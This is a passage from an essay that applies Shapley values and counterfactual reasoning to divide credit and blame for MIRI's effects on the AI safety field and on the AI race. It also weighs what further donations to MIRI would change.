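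Splitting MIRI into Yudkowsky and the institute has a similar effect on the original example. If neither could have made the case without the other, they get 8.3 points each, Bostrom gets 25 and the funder gets 58.3. If either could have made the case alone, they still get 8.3 each, but the funder rises to 75 and Bostrom falls to 8.3, even though he did the same thing in both versions.

Yudkowsky did not need the institute to have his ideas, but he probably needed it to develop and spread them as he did, so neither version is quite right. Open Philanthropy faced a similar problem in its 2020 survey. When someone credited coaching from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between the organisation and the coach. An even split is easy to apply, but it is a convention and does not measure who mattered more.

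Whichever unit people choose for assigning credit, they should also use it for harms. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, the host credits Yudkowsky with laying the foundation of the AI safety movement. His guest, who runs PauseAI US, complains that Yudkowsky's public behaviour alienates people her group needs to reach. If she is right, someone who credits MIRI with all of Yudkowsky's essays should also count this behaviour against MIRI. A donor has good reason to judge MIRI separately from Yudkowsky, since a donation to MIRI supports an organisation with other staff and other plans.

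### Past credit and the next dollar

A fair division of past credit can be a bad guide to what to do next. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 and cannot get it back. Alice can do 15 units of good by completing the joint project or 10 by funding her own, so she should complete the joint one. But her Shapley value would be 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for her own. If she tried to maximise her credit, she would fund her own project and do 5 fewer units of good.

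Defenders of Shapley values reply that Bob's money is now fixed, so Alice is the only contributor who still has a choice to make, and for a single contributor the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact. This is correct but incomplete, because donors often respond to one another over many years, and one who always waits for others to pay first may find that they stop paying. When others can still change their plans, it makes sense to agree on a plan together.

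MIRI's early warnings are like the money Bob has already spent, because a donor today cannot buy more of them. They may still be a reason to give, either as a reward that encourages others to take up neglected problems or as evidence that MIRI chooses its work well. That evidence is weaker if the organisation has changed. During the 2025 fundraiser, someone asked what MIRI's past projects showed about its ability to carry out future ones. An employee answered that MIRI was "nearly a ship of Theseus", referring to the ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced. The employee could not offer useful comparisons because MIRI planned to do things it had never tried, and suggested judging it by the book and the publicity around it.

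By that standard, the recent evidence is encouraging. Zvi quotes Soares describing a meeting planned with one member of Congress. About six members came, and they asked basic questions such as how much time was left. The meeting followed Coxon's resignation, so it is hard to say how much of their interest MIRI had created, but MIRI was ready to answer their questions.

A donor also has to consider what more money would change. MIRI tries to keep two years of spending in reserve, and before the fundraiser it expected to be $6 million short. It has since received $16.3 million from the fundraiser and the two large gifts it announced in June 2026. Further donations are therefore unlikely to decide whether MIRI survives. They matter only if MIRI can use them to grow or would otherwise run short later.

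### Luck, harm and intention

A bet can be good even if it fails. A 5% chance of 1,000 points is worth 50 points in expectation, although it usually yields nothing. The same MIRI employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet", even though it produced essentially nothing. Expected results are the better measure of MIRI's decisions, but what it has done for the world is better measured by actual results. Outsiders can judge a bet only if they know the odds, and MIRI did most of this research in private. The employee believes MIRI's forecasts of its own success are well calibrated, but gives no record that others could check.

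Judging MIRI by expected results would also take away some of its credit. In 2007 nobody could have counted on Yudkowsky's essays reaching Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who later funded much of the field. If MIRI gets credit for promising research that failed, it should get less for reaching Tallinn, which was partly luck.

One can subtract harm from the good or report it separately. Suppose MIRI's share of the credit for the field is 16.7 points, and a faster race does 30 points of harm for which MIRI, an investor and a founder were all necessary. MIRI's share of the harm is 10 points, which leaves it with 6.7. Shapley values for separate results add up, so the total is the same whether one subtracts the harm before or after dividing.

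Reporting both numbers is better, because readers who disagree about the size of the harm can then do their own subtraction. A single total can also hide large effects that cancel out. In Open Philanthropy's survey, an influence that greatly helped one person and greatly hindered another of equal weight would have scored zero, the same as one that nobody had heard of. Deciding whether MIRI was good for the world overall still requires subtracting the harm from the good, as in the break-even calculation for acceleration.

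The argument that something would have happened anyway should count equally for good and harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, where the first release does all the damage. If any one of them had held back, the others would still have caused the damage, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Under Shapley values, each is responsible for a tenth of the damage. So anyone who gives MIRI a share of the credit for the safety field, even though Bostrom might have been enough, should also give it a share of the blame for the race, even if others would have started one.

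Whether MIRI deserves praise or blame also depends on what it intended and could have foreseen. It meant to recruit safety researchers, not to help start OpenAI. But its staff already worried in 2011 about spreading knowledge useful for building AGI, so they knew about this kind of risk. That makes MIRI more responsible than if the harm had been a complete surprise, though less than if it had wanted a race. Unintended good should earn less praise, just as unintended harm earns less blame. If Dario Amodei founded a more careful company partly because he thought MIRI's strategy was bad, MIRI influenced the outcome but hardly earned praise for it.

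Shapira's guest, Holly Elmore, blames Yudkowsky for a plan that MIRI never carried out. She says he wanted his team to build an AI and use it to take control of the world, and that he has never reflected on whether this would have been acceptable. Shapira thinks he would have involved more people as the plan progressed. Their disagreement matters for whether to trust Yudkowsky, but a plan that was never carried out belongs in a list of MIRI's effects only where it influenced someone.

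### Whether research and influence can be separated

Judging MIRI's influence apart from its research assumes that each would have had some effect without the other. In a made-up example, MIRI's persuasion alone would have been worth 40 points and its research alone 10, but together they were worth 80. The extra 30 points exist only because MIRI did both. Without the persuasion, MIRI would have lost 70 points, and without the research it would have lost 40. These losses add up to 110 points, more than the actual 80, because both include the extra 30. The Shapley value splits the extra points evenly, giving persuasion 55 and research 25. "MIRI's influence apart from its research" could therefore mean anything from 40 to 70 points, depending on how the extra 30 are divided.

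There are good reasons to think MIRI's research and its outreach helped each other. Russell and Norvig's textbook summarised a scholarly chapter by Yudkowsky, and the Future of Life Institute's list of research priorities included MIRI's technical agenda. Both gave MIRI's warnings a standing that blog posts would not have had. In the other direction, Evan Hubinger read Yudkowsky's essays at school and later wrote a leading paper on deceptive alignment with people he met at a MIRI programme. The paper on corrigibility is hard to classify as either research or outreach, since it contains mathematics but mattered mainly because it gave other people problems to work on.

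On the other hand, much of MIRI's influence came before its research. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences and MIRI held its first seven Singularity Summits before MIRI turned mainly to mathematics in 2013, and essays convinced Tallinn. Many later recruits came through the essays or the Harry Potter novel and did not need to think well of MIRI's work on logical induction. The research sometimes made MIRI less persuasive. Karnofsky took the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that its concern was mistaken, and Open Philanthropy's review may have discouraged other donors.

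Separating MIRI's influence from its research therefore works fairly well for the years before 2013 and for the people who came to the field through popular writing. It works badly for the alignment research that followed, because the same papers both presented results and invited people to join the field. For that period, giving a range is more honest than assigning all the joint benefit to one side.

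### Counting each effect once

One can avoid most double counting by choosing a final result, listing everyone it depended on, and dividing the credit once, with none given separately for the steps that led to it. For example, MIRI's summer programme contributed to Hubinger's paper on deceptive alignment, which helped to inspire Apollo Research. If the final result is Apollo's safety tests, MIRI gets a share of the credit because of Hubinger's training and the paper, so one should not count those again as separate achievements. The paper also led to other work, and one can divide the credit for that separately. Where nobody can estimate the final results, one can count recruits instead, but then has to leave out what those recruits went on to do.

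Likewise, if MIRI gets credit for persuading Tallinn to give, it should not also get full credit for everything his money paid for. Open Philanthropy could not tell how much respondents to its survey were crediting it for funding other organisations on the list, and it advised readers to mostly ignore its own high score.

Critics can make the same mistake with harm. Someone who blames MIRI separately for DeepMind's funding, for OpenAI's founding in reaction to DeepMind, and for the race between them counts much of the same harm three times.
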